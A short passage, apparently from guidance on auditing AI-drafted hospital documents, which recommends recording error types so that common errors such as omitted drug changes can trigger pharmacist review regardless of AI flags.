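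Auditors should also record the type of each error they find. If most errors are omitted drug changes, for example, the hospital can have a pharmacist review every draft for a patient whose drugs changed, whether or not the AI flags it.
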